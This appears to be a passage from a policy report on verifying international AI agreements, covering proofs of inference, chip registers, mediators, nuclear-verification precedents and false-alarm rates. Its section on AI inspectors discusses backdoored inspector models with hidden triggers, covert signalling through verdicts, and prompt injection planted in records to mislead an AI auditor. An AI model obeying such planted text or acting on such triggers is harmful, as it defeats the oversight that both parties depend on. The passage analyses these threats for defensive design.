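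Only the 803 seconds was measured, and the model was small by current standards. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya assumes that proving time rises with the square root of model size, as it roughly did in zkLLM's own tests. A proof would then take ten times as long, and the same assurance would require 1,000 chips. If proving time rose in direct proportion to size, it would require 10,000 chips, or 5% of the fleet. Real requests are also longer. At an average of 6,000 tokens, each proof would take at least three times the measured 803 seconds.

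Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares several by the time they need per weight and per token. The table converts these figures to the same job, a 2,048-token request to a model that uses 13 billion weights.

| System | Time for the job | Basis of the figure | Does it hide the private data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 803 seconds | Measured | Yes |
| FlashProve | About 15 seconds | Scaled from a larger model and shorter requests | Yes |
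| *Sable* | 13 to 20 seconds | Scaled from a model with 32 billion weights | No, its developers leave this to later work |

Some of the improvement comes from newer chips. At FlashProve's rate, 100 chips could make about 580,000 proofs a day. Even if proving time rose in direct proportion to model size, a model 100 times larger would take about 25 minutes per proof, and 100 chips would still make 5,800 proofs a day, enough to limit violations to about 0.05%. FlashProve's rate was measured on requests of 1,024 tokens, and longer requests would probably take more time per token, because the model compares each token with more of the others.

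Other recent results are less encouraging. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proving times of 104 to 526 seconds on ordinary processors for 16 tokens from versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *NanoZK* (2026) builds its proofs layer by layer, but measured complete layers only at sizes well below GPT-2's and estimated the rest.

Some of the fastest methods are fast because they reveal more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the Prover commits to all of a model's intermediate values, then reveals only those along one path through the network. This takes milliseconds, but each proof is about 3.4 megabytes and includes some of the model's weights. After 3,000 checks, the Verifier would have about 10 gigabytes of this material. The method could still be useful inside an evaluation environment, where the clusters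 can read the records anyway.

For training, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves most of the work on a single 512-token challenge in 16 to 131 seconds, for models with up to 13 billion weights. Committing to the weights takes about another two minutes per billion, or about half an hour for the largest model. Weights change throughout training, so the Prover would probably have to repeat the commitment for every checkpoint the Verifier challenged.

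Besides being slow, most proof systems prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chip did, because they work with whole numbers. The result may therefore not match the tap's hash. *Sable* specifies every rounding step but does not hide the data. According to Cankaya, reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a zero-knowledge proof is an open problem. Standard systems also reveal the model's architecture, such as how many layers it has, which a developer may want to keep secret.

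The proof software can also contain mistakes that let someone prove a false statement. In 2019, the developers of Zcash, a cryptocurrency that relies on zero-knowledge proofs, disclosed that one of their engineers had found a flaw that would have let an attacker create counterfeit coins undetected. A Prover that found such a flaw in an agreement's proof system could use it to prove false claims undetected.

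For now, replay in an evaluation environment looks like the better main method, at least for inference. Zero-knowledge proofs can strengthen it later without any new taps. The hashes don't expire, so a Verifier could ask in 2030 for a proof about a record from 2027, as long as the agreement requires the Prover to keep the record. A Prover that has found a way to fool the replay would therefore have to worry about being caught later.

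### Deciding whether the computation was allowed

Replay and proofs can show that a certain model gave a certain answer to a certain request, but not whether the agreement permitted it. The contract in the example might be for pumps in a waterworks or in a secret enrichment plant, and the replay would match in both cases.

A program can check some rules without judgement. It can compare the hash of the model's weights with a list of approved models, tell from the replayed computation whether it was training or inference, and run an agreed safety test on a model after confirming that the fleet uses the same one. But rules about purpose depend on what a text means, and a determined Prover can easily avoid any words on a list of suspicious terms.

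Cankaya suggests giving this task to AI inspectors, which are language models that read the records inside the evaluation environment. Hausenloy and Li built an early version using Anthropic's model Claude. It reads measurements such as power use and temperature, classifies the chip's work as training or serving customers, and gives its confidence and reasons. Anthropic's system Clio analyses how customers use Claude and shows staff only general summaries. Clio has detected coordinated misuse, but Anthropic chose not to connect it to automatic enforcement.

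Agentic Witnessing, a protocol that Cankaya also describes, is closer to what an agreement needs. An AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer can carry up to two bits of information, so 3,000 answers could carry up to 6,000 bits out of the building. The environment should therefore combine the answers into one weekly result before anything leaves.

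Both sides have to trust the same inspector model, because all the clusters must run it for their outputs to match. Each side can keep a copy of the weights and test it as much as it likes, but nobody can reliably find a hidden trigger by studying a model's weights. The Verifier has to worry about a trigger phrase that makes the inspector approve anything, and the Prover about one that makes it use a "fail" verdict to answer a spy's question about the confidential records.

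Each side could choose one AI inspector, and every cluster would run both. If one objection is enough for a "fail", the Verifier's inspector can use false objections to send signals. If a "fail" needs two objections, the Prover's inspector can protect a cheater by not objecting. An inspector trained by a third party may be easier to accept, but both sides would then have to trust the third party.

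A Prover could also use the records themselves to mislead an AI inspector, by arranging for a request to contain a sentence that tells any AI reading it to report a harmless engineering project. Agentic Witnessing lists this attack, called prompt injection, among the threats to its protocol.

Even an honest inspector may be wrong too often. If it wrongly objects to one in 1,000 harmless records, a weekly sample of 3,000 would lead to at least one false objection in 95% of weeks. To keep false objections to fewer than one week in 20, it could wrongly object to no more than about one record in 58,000. A slower and more capable inspector could recheck the records the first one flags, but this helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

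If the Prover keeps its records, a better software inspector can check them again later, so a cheater would have to evade detection by software that nobody has written yet. Each new inspector also analyzes the confidential records in new ways, so the Prover should be able to examine and approve it before it is used.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that a mutually trusted AI system could be very useful for checking complex properties if the technology develops favourably. Until someone has measured how often AI inspectors fail against a determined opponent, the weekly "pass" or "fail" should depend only on rules that a simple program can check. The parties could still run AI inspectors alongside that program, without releasing their verdicts, to learn how often the inspectors are wrong.

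## Giving tasks to an independent mediator

A mediator is a third party that both rivals allow to perform a defined task. Cankaya's evaluation environment needs one to supply the third cluster. Other parts of the system need mediators too, for example to keep the list of declared chips and to examine the evidence when the two sides disagree about a record.

If the parties split the work among several mediators, they can give each one only the secrets its job requires, and replace one without losing the others. A single agency that knew where every chip was, had inspectors in every data centre and judged every dispute would be a valuable target for spies, and one scandal could stop all its work.

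| Job | What the mediator must know | Harm it could do | How to limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the register of chips | How many chips each site has, and the details of those it checks | Leak a list of targets, or remove chips from the list | Encrypted entries, and a daily hash of the whole register |
| Carrying out inspections | What is in the rooms on the agreed route | Spy, or ignore a violation | Mixed teams that report only agreed findings |
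| Hosting a neutral site | Who enters and which machines are there | Copy data, cut the power or seize the machines | Guards from both sides, and no access to raw records |
| Holding one of several keys | The text it is signing | Help one state overrule the other | A key that can extend the current rules but not change them |
| Supplying a third monitoring device | The device's design | Build in a leak or a false result | Both sides take random copies apart |
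| Ruling on disputed facts | The disputed hash, and sometimes the record behind it | Give a false ruling | Narrow questions and written reasons |

Two states could give a mediator a third key for extending their chips' firmware before it expires. If any two of the three keys can extend the current version, neither state alone can stop the other's chips by refusing to sign, or secretly extend an old version. Changes to the rules should still need both states' signatures.

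### Following a chip from the factory

Keeping the register of chip locations is the largest of these tasks. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such a register, but only three include inspections of chip factories.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a register in unusual detail. Their draft treaty, published by MIRI, would ban large training runs under a coalition led by the United States and China. A "Coalition Technical Body" would keep track of every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under these rules, one of the fleet's 200,000 chips might have the following history:

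1. The body's staff monitor the factories that make the processor and its memory. After workers have joined the two and tested the chip, its serial number goes into the register.
2. The manufacturer gives at least 14 days' notice that it wants to ship the chip. The body approves the transfer and may send inspectors to watch.
3. The chip arrives at the Prover's data centre. Its entry now gives its location, its type and its connections to other chips.
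4. The Prover sends an updated register at least every 90 days.
5. Years later the chip breaks. It still counts as a working chip until inspectors certify its destruction, because the Prover could otherwise report good chips as scrap.

The mediator can then balance the books:

missing chips = opening stock + arrivals − departures − destroyed chips − closing count

If the fleet starts a quarter with 200,000 chips, receives 12,000, sends away 3,000 and destroys 1,000, it should have 208,000. If inspectors count 207,500, the Prover has to explain what happened to 500 chips.

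Nuclear inspectors balance plutonium in much the same way, but chips are easier to track because inspectors can count them exactly. Inspectors have to measure plutonium, and a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1% could lose track of 80 kilograms, ten times what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

Inspectors need to check the register in two ways. They will find missing chips by picking random entries and looking for the chips listed, and unregistered chips by picking random racks and looking up every chip in them. If 10,000 of the fleet's 200,000 chips were missing, checking 59 random entries would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 1,000 were missing, inspectors would have to check 598 entries for the same chance. Labels are easy to copy, so inspectors should also have each chip sign a fresh random number with its secret key. Teams should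 visit all the sites within a few hours, or the Prover could move the same chips from one site to the next ahead of them.

To check ownership, the mediator picks a sale at random from the manufacturer's records and asks the buyer to show the chips, which would expose a shell company that had passed them on. Memory shipments provide a separate check. An H100 uses five stacks of fast memory, so if suppliers shipped 5 million stacks for it, there should be about a million chips. If the register listed only 980,000, another 20,000 would need explaining, although some of those would be chips spoiled at the factory.

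This kind of tracking is possible because so few companies are involved. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Taiwan would need a special arrangement because Beijing does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. China has a smaller supply chain of its own, so the mediator would also need staff in Chinese factories.

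A full register would show a rival which buildings to bomb and which companies were expanding. To reduce this risk, each state could encrypt its own entries and give the mediator their hashes and the total for each site. It would decrypt only the entries drawn for checking. The mediator could also combine all the hashes into one, as the taps do, and publish it every day. Each owner could then confirm that its entries were still there, so the mediator could not remove any without being noticed.

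### Chips that nobody declared

Even perfect monitoring of declared chips proves little if the Prover also has hidden ones. Suppose the Verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that the Prover is doing a forbidden training run, and that a cheater would be equally likely to use declared or hidden chips. If monitoring of the declared chips finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 5%. It should fall by even less, because a cheater that knew about the monitoring would use hidden chips.

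Nobody has a complete list of where the world's AI chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a company but identified the buildings for only 15% of them. Epoch AI was looking only for large facilities, so a determined search would find more. But if a worldwide register missed even one chip in a thousand, about 20,200 would be unaccounted for, enough for two secret runs on 10,000 chips each. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so even the Chinese government may not know where all of its chips are.

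Their draft therefore includes a search. Authorities would begin monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, then spend two years on the rest. They would study sales records, interview the technicians who install cooling systems, and visit sites with heavy power use, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had turned them into data centres. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad.

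Koopmanschap and Barten think the search matters mainly when the agreement begins, because a register that caught all new chips would stop the hidden stock from growing. Hidden chips would also age. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. On that trend, 10,000 hidden chips could do two years from now what would take 90,000 today. The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research on algorithms, but such a restriction is much harder to verify than a count of chips.

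This part of the agreement needs trust that no device can supply. A device can confirm that a registered chip is in the right rack, but it can't detect an undeclared warehouse. The Verifier has to believe that the sales records are genuine, that the rival's police searched properly and that its own spies would have noticed a secret site. A mediator can compare these sources, but if one government controls them all, it can make them agree.

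The objection is weaker where the Prover doesn't control some of the evidence. A state that imports its memory chips can't easily falsify the foreign supplier's accounts. As China makes more of its own chips, foreign companies will hold fewer records of its purchases. China has a similar worry about the United States, because most suppliers of American chips are in countries that are allied with the United States or depend on it.

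### Inspectors who work for neither side

The IAEA is the usual model for an independent inspectorate. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and by its own count it uses over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals (quoted by Scher and colleagues). A state can refuse individual inspectors, and the agency must protect any commercial secrets its inspectors learn. Inspectors would learn less from occasional visits to a data centre, because computations leave no physical traces, as AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out. They would have to stay on site or rely on records from the taps.

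The IAEA has also made the mistake of looking only at declared sites. Before 1991 it regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material and found nothing wrong, while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same site. The agency's governors responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared material in countries that accept it.

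To find such material, the IAEA needs help from governments with satellites and spies. In 1993 it demanded a special inspection in North Korea, based partly on American satellite pictures. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA could report the problem but could not force North Korea to let inspectors in.

Taking intelligence from governments can also destroy an inspectorate's reputation. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to disarm Iraq. Governments lent it most of its experts. Because Iraq was hiding evidence, UNSCOM also accepted help from several intelligence services. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's remote-camera system and used it to eavesdrop on the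 Iraqi military without the commission's knowledge. UNSCOM had left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British bombing, and never returned.

Its replacement, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them. Hans Blix, who led it, accepted tips from governments but refused to give them information in return. UNMOVIC worked in Iraq from November 2002 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Although it was independent, its findings did not dissuade the United States and its allies from invading the following March.

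The MIRI draft does the opposite of what Blix did by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives from inspectors, who may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. Scher and colleagues want both countries to be able to reach their own conclusions. The drawback is that anything an inspector writes down reaches the rival's intelligence service, and only the inspector's judgement determines what is left out. It would be safer to give both countries the complete results of agreed measurements, and to keep photographs, notes and interviews within a small joint team.

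Mixed teams are better at preventing false results than at preventing leaks. Suppose each inspector has an independent 5% chance of secretly working for a state. If three must sign every report, the chance that all three work for a state is one in 8,000. But the chance that a team of ten includes at least one such inspector is 40%. Several people should therefore check each result, but as few as possible should see the secret information used to produce it.

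### Neutral ground and neutral equipment

*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a "mutually verified data center", where computers could check confidential records without exposing them. A neutral country could host it. According to the Oxford Martin report, agreements to pool resources can already be verified, because shared institutions usually give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pooled resources. A jointly owned verification site might benefit from the same openness.

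Moving records to another country exposes them on the way, so Cankaya's small environments inside the Prover's own data centres look safer for routine checks. A neutral site would be more useful for jobs that involve both sides' secrets, such as comparing two models. Scher and colleagues mention that important AI hardware could also be kept in third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner left the agreement. The host country would then have a lot of power over both rivals, and either might threaten it.

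Finding a neutral host may be difficult because many countries depend on American chips and accept American conditions to get them. *Verifying The Stack* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, calls for third-party overseers to become a regular part of deploying American AI hardware abroad. The firm discloses that it already does such work for a supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university, with the US Commerce Department's approval. Even if an overseer approved by the US government is competent, China would have no reason to accept it as a mediator.

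Equipment from a neutral country can be compromised too. For decades, more than 100 governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in Switzerland. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and that its customers had been using rigged machines. If a mediator supplies the third tap or cluster, both sides should therefore take random copies apart, just as they do with each other's. And if the mediator buys the same American chips that the Verifier uses, a flaw in them could affect two of the three devices.

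The Trilateral Initiative came closest to using a mediator between nuclear rivals. The IAEA was legally independent, but it would have relied on equipment built by each host, which would have weakened its findings. A mediator for an AI agreement should bring its own device or help build a shared one.

Norway designed a measuring device with Britain, and showed that a country without nuclear weapons can do useful work on them without learning how to make one. Britain could not simply show Norway a warhead, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons. But the two countries are allies, and Norway was one of the two parties in the exercise, so we can learn little from its experience about how a mediator would cope with pressure from both sides.

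### Who decides what happened

When states dispute facts, the mediator should answer questions such as "Does this record match this hash?" and leave the states to decide whether anyone broke the agreement. The nuclear test-ban organisation in Vienna works roughly this way. It collects data from about 300 monitoring stations, sends it to member states with its own analysis, and lets them judge whether a tremor was a nuclear explosion. The stations digitally sign their data, so neither the host country nor the organisation can alter it unnoticed after it leaves the instrument.

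The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, but it depends on host countries to send data continuously. In August 2019, after a fatal explosion at a Russian missile-testing site, several Russian stations stopped transmitting for a time. Russia said that sending the data was voluntary. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, so the organisation could not send inspectors. Under an AI agreement, the mediator could receive a third copy of every tap's hashes, and any gap would count as a failure.

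The MIRI draft gives the final decision on alleged violations to an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. A state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this does not resolve the complaint, the council decides by consensus, so either country can veto a finding against itself.

The council must also approve surprise inspections of suspected sites by consensus. Once it approves one, the host must give access within 24 hours, and each country can receive at most 20 a year. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft takes as its model, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. Even so, members have apparently never requested one. An AI agreement could let each side order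 a few inspections a year without anyone's approval, within limits on where inspectors may go. The draft's limit of 20 would then do more to prevent abuse than the veto does.

### Proposals for an AI verification body

Several other proposals for an international body are less detailed. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, proposes an "IAEA for AI" to assure governments that nobody is conducting secret training runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that an international network of government AI safety institutes oversee audits of models, information security and company governance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies also help their members with peaceful technology, and suggests that an AI agreement could attract members the same way.

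Expert proposals from 2026 are much more modest. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the United States and China share selected information about new threats and ways to test for dangerous capabilities, partly through unofficial meetings. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposes a joint technical working group, designated contacts for emergencies, and meetings of scientists in third countries. Xiao, who is at Tsinghua University, says such meetings have become harder to arrange and that researchers need to know that attending won't damage their careers or future travel. Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese and Western researchers, discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. A third country could host any of this work without seeing confidential records, so hosting it would be a sensible first job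 for a mediator.

Dong, also at Tsinghua, explains why an existing Western institution might not be acceptable, though Dong was writing about safety tests for AI models, not devices in data centres. Dong argues that American institutions write most of the standards by which American companies' models count as safe or dangerous, and that access to the most advanced models depends more on political alliances than on safety records. In Dong's view, Washington's safety terms also help it protect its companies and justify export controls. Dong concedes that Washington gets little reassurance from a Chinese safety promise that nobody outside China can check.

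Dong proposes that both countries design a system of continuous verification, in which third parties run tests that others can repeat. The commentary doesn't name a suitable third party. Xiao reports that some people in Washington see the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai, as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. One side would oppose a body attached to either from the start. Both Tsinghua authors are academics, and Xiao acknowledges that Beijing has not publicly said what it wants from the official dialogue.

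An agreement could partly address the Chinese objection by separating the people who write a standard from those who apply it. Experts from both countries would agree on a test and publish it, and the mediator would run it and report the result. If the mediator could also revise the test, both governments would compete to control who is appointed to it.

### A mediator or direct inspection

The United States and the Soviet Union did not use a mediator when they limited their missiles. Each sent its own inspectors, who could recognise the other's weapons and report directly to their own government. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gate of a former missile factory for up to 13 years and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, vehicles that left it. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China would also insist on verifying an AI agreement themselves.

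Direct inspection gives access to a data centre to people who work for the government most likely to want its secrets. Disputes about other subjects can also disrupt it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over hardware and military AI leaves any bilateral discussion of AI safety exposed to disputes about intent, access and verification. A mediator might keep working during such a dispute, but that is far from certain. Iran, for example, suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites.

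A mediator's reports could also reassure other countries, which have an interest in the result. If the two rivals inspected only each other, everyone else would have to take their word for it, including countries whose own AI developers were being asked to stop.

Argentina and Brazil combine the two approaches. Since the early 1990s, their joint nuclear agency has sent inspectors from each country to the other's facilities, and the IAEA also checks both countries. The two countries had begun visiting each other's nuclear sites in the 1980s, before the agency existed. The United States and China have not made such visits to each other's data centres.

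A first AI agreement could use a similar combination. Each rival would keep its own taps, clusters and inspectors, and its intelligence services would keep searching for hidden chips. The mediator would supply the third cluster, keep the register's hashes and totals, and answer narrow questions about disputed records. If the mediator proved corrupt or one side withdrew from it, both rivals would still have the evidence they had collected themselves.

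## Testing the system together and handling alarms

Even if nobody cheats, the two sides' evidence will sometimes conflict. A cosmic ray may flip a bit in a tap, or a technician may log the wrong batch size, and the replay won't match the records. Nobody knows how often this would happen in a complete monitoring system, because nobody has built one. If the parties learn the rate only after the agreement takes effect, the Verifier won't be able to tell whether its first ten mismatches are normal.

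The United States had this problem with Soviet nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed by the two countries in 1974, limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves recorded abroad, using a formula based largely on tests in Nevada. The hard rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits these waves better than the rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size looked larger. In the 1980s the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded in 1988 that the measurements were consistent with compliance.

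### The Joint Verification Experiment

Neither country had ratified the treaty by then. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, a disagreement over verification procedures was delaying ratification, and in 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories went to Geneva to help the diplomats resolve the dispute.

The American government wanted to measure large Soviet explosions at the test site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable, starting with the nearest part. Analysts use electrical pulses to measure how fast the cable shortens, then calculate the size of the explosion from that speed. Soviet officials preferred to rely on seismic waves.

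In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both sides' methods on one explosion at each test site. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk. The hosts measured their own explosions too, and each country recorded the ground waves at its own stations. On the day of the first test, the White House said the United States hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988).

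The experiment also helped to correct the formula for estimating an explosion's size from ground waves. American officials said that estimates made from a distance could be wrong by a factor of about two, so a permitted explosion of 150 kilotons might look like one of 300. Some specialists thought that calibration at the Soviet site could reduce the factor to 1.3, so that the same explosion would look like 195 kilotons at most.

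The two countries then wrote a new verification protocol. It allowed on-site measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and it let the host fit devices to the cables to block signals that might reveal the weapon's design. The treaty took effect in December 1990, and the James Martin Center credits the experiment with making ratification possible.

Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. That may have helped the negotiations, but it did not make the measurements harder to falsify. Both hosts had announced their explosions in advance, and neither tried to cheat. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, so American inspectors never used the new protocol there. The experiment is good evidence that a joint trial can end a technical dispute, but much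 weaker evidence that the resulting system would have caught a violation. A trial of AI monitoring equipment therefore needs to include people who try to defeat it.

Scientists can start joint tests before their governments do. In April 1988, four months before the Nevada explosion, American and Soviet scientists set off 10 tons of TNT under the Black Rock Desert (Black Rock Desert Wiki, *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment*). They ran the experiment with an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council.

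### Research that rivals can share

In a joint trial, engineers from both countries work on the same problem, and some of what they learn could make one side's AI more powerful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four dangers. Joint research might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a participant the chance to plant something harmful.

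Bucknall and colleagues judge research on verification and shared protocols to be less risky than shared infrastructure or tests of what models can do. A method for confirming how much computing a training run used does not improve the next model. The research could still expose secrets if it required detailed knowledge of a chip, but some proposed devices work independently of the chip's design. For example, building a network tap requires knowledge only of the network. They also warn that a participant could insert a "verification backdoor" that would let it fake compliance. They suggest developing the equipment in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

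Simple equipment, such as optical splitters, is easier to share. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are more likely to leak useful information. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a test of how well a model helps with cyberattacks could also be used to train a model to carry them out. It adds that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Carnegie Endowment also sees only a small difference between testing for a capability and building it, but considers technical discussions of this kind "delicate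 but doable".

A trial of monitoring equipment can avoid most of the security risk by testing something harmless. An evaluation environment runs a test the same way whether the questions are about nerve agents or chess, so the engineers can use chess questions and no government has to share its dangerous ones. The trial can also use old AI chips, which limits the computing power a partner could misuse.

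The two countries could agree on a specification for the taps, build them separately and meet to connect the results, so they don't need a joint laboratory either. Each side should write its own code anyway to avoid sharing flaws. The Carnegie Endowment, which thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, recommends that each country make progress on its own.

Some of this work could begin before either government decides to sign an agreement. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises a paper that proposes five lines of effort, on the premise that keeping the option of engagement open serves American interests. *Verification for International AI Governance*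 adds that research now can reduce the costs and security concerns of a later agreement.

### From a threat list to wider use

The parties could test the system in six stages, moving to the next stage only after meeting a condition they set beforehand. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Stage | What the two sides do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threat list | Describe the ways to cheat, spy or sabotage that each side fears | Both sign one list, and every item has a test |
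| Joint prototype | Connect taps and an evaluation environment to a few dozen old chips | In 300,000 honest checks, no failure survives a repeat, and the system catches 299 out of 299 planted violations |
| Attacks | Experts from both countries and outside teams try to cheat and to steal a planted secret | Engineers have repaired every known flaw, and a new team fails for 90 days |
| Mock inspection | Each side inspects a civilian data centre while the other acts as host | Inspectors find the unregistered chips that the host has hidden, and don't learn a fake secret it has left there |
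| Small pilot | Monitor 1,000 chips in each country for nine months while they serve real customers | The parties know the false-alarm rate, and have explained every alarm within 30 days |
| Wider use | Extend monitoring to 5% of the fleet, then a quarter, then all of it | In the three months after each extension, no more than four alarms survive a repeat |

The threat list can start with dangers from outsiders, such as a criminal group stealing the weights, because both sides can write these down without accusing each other. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Bessent as saying that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from obtaining advanced models. The two sides also have some shared vocabulary. Brookings and CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019,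 and the project has produced three reports on AI terms.

The prototype's conditions come from the sampling formula. If 300,000 honest checks produce no failure that persists when the check is repeated, the parties can be 95% confident that fewer than one honest check in 100,000 would produce one. If the system catches 299 planted violations in a row, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of violations of that type.

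The parties can estimate how many flaws the attacks missed by comparing the teams' lists. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably finds about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because both teams will find the easy flaws.

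Either government could also save its best attack for later. The parties can't prevent this, which is the main reason to include outside teams, who earn money only by reporting what they find. A trial also teaches each state which attacks fail, but a state would learn that anyway from a private replica of the system.

Each team in the mock inspection should be rewarded for winning. In Britain and Norway's friendly first exercise, everyone came away confident, but in the stricter second one, the inspectors left without a workable plan. If that happened in the mock inspection, the stage would count as failed, and the parties would have to agree on more access before trying again.

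A pilot on working chips is necessary because laboratory equipment is handled with unusual care. Shih and colleagues write that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will require more testing and engagement with public authorities and industry practitioners. Data-centre operators know which cables come loose and which updates cause faults, and both problems could set off an alarm.

The whole sequence would probably take two years or more. The 1988 experiment took nine months from the summit to the second explosion, but its measuring equipment already existed. A crisis might create demand for an agreement sooner, so it makes sense to finish the threat list, the prototype and the attacks in advance. These first three stages expose no working data centre.

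### Forty false alarms a year

At zkLLM's speed, 100 of the fleet's 200,000 chips could make proofs for about 11,000 requests a day. Suppose that one honest check in 100,000 fails. The rate is invented, and the pilot would have to measure it. The expected number of false alarms in a year is

11,000 × 365 × 1/100,000 ≈ 40

A Verifier that treated every alarm as a violation would accuse an honest rival every nine days. If it ran only 3,000 checks a week, it would get one or two false alarms a year but take much longer to notice a small violation.

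Nine months of the pilot would provide about 3 million checks and, at this rate, 30 false alarms. A count of 30 typically varies by five or six by chance, so the parties could estimate the false-alarm rate to within about 20%.

Most false alarms should disappear when the evaluation environment repeats the check. If a cosmic ray hit the checking computer, the chance that the repeat also fails is one in 100,000. Repeating does not help if the error is in the record, for example because the Prover's chip made a mistake while answering the customer. If the checking computers cause 90% of false alarms, repeating the checks leaves four of the 40 false alarms.

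Repeating a check after an alarm will not clear a cheater if the check always gives the same answer for the same record. Exact replay does, but an AI inspector may not. If an inspector recognises a forbidden request half of the time, and its errors are independent, it will object twice in a row only a quarter of the time. The parties should therefore repeat a failed replay and clear the alarm if the repeat passes, but send an AI inspector's objections to a different inspector.

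### How a cheater could hide among them

A cheater might break the rules so rarely that its failed checks look like ordinary faults. Suppose its violations raise the expected number of alarms from 40 a year to 50. Ordinary faults alone would produce 50 or more alarms in about 7% of years, so a total of 50 would be weak evidence of cheating. The ten extra alarms correspond to about 42,000 forbidden requests a day out of 17 billion. That is the work of half a chip, which could still be enough to design a weapon.

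Repeat tests make this cheater much easier to notice. They reduce false alarms to about four a year but still flag all ten violations, for a total of about 14 alarms. An honest prover would have 14 or more alarms by chance in fewer than one year in 10,000.

A Prover can't hide a large violation this way. If it disguised a training run on 10,000 chips as customer requests, about 550 checks would fail every day.

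A Prover that plans to cheat could start during the pilot, using unreliable equipment or causing faults on purpose so that the parties accept a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 as normal. The fleet would then produce about 400 false alarms a year, and another 30 alarms caused by cheating would attract no attention. The Verifier can run the same chips and software at home to check what rate is normal. Under a reciprocal agreement, both countries' rates are on record, and a Prover whose equipment fails ten times as often as its rival's has to explain why. The parties should also lower the accepted rate whenever engineers fix a common fault.

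### Faults as signals

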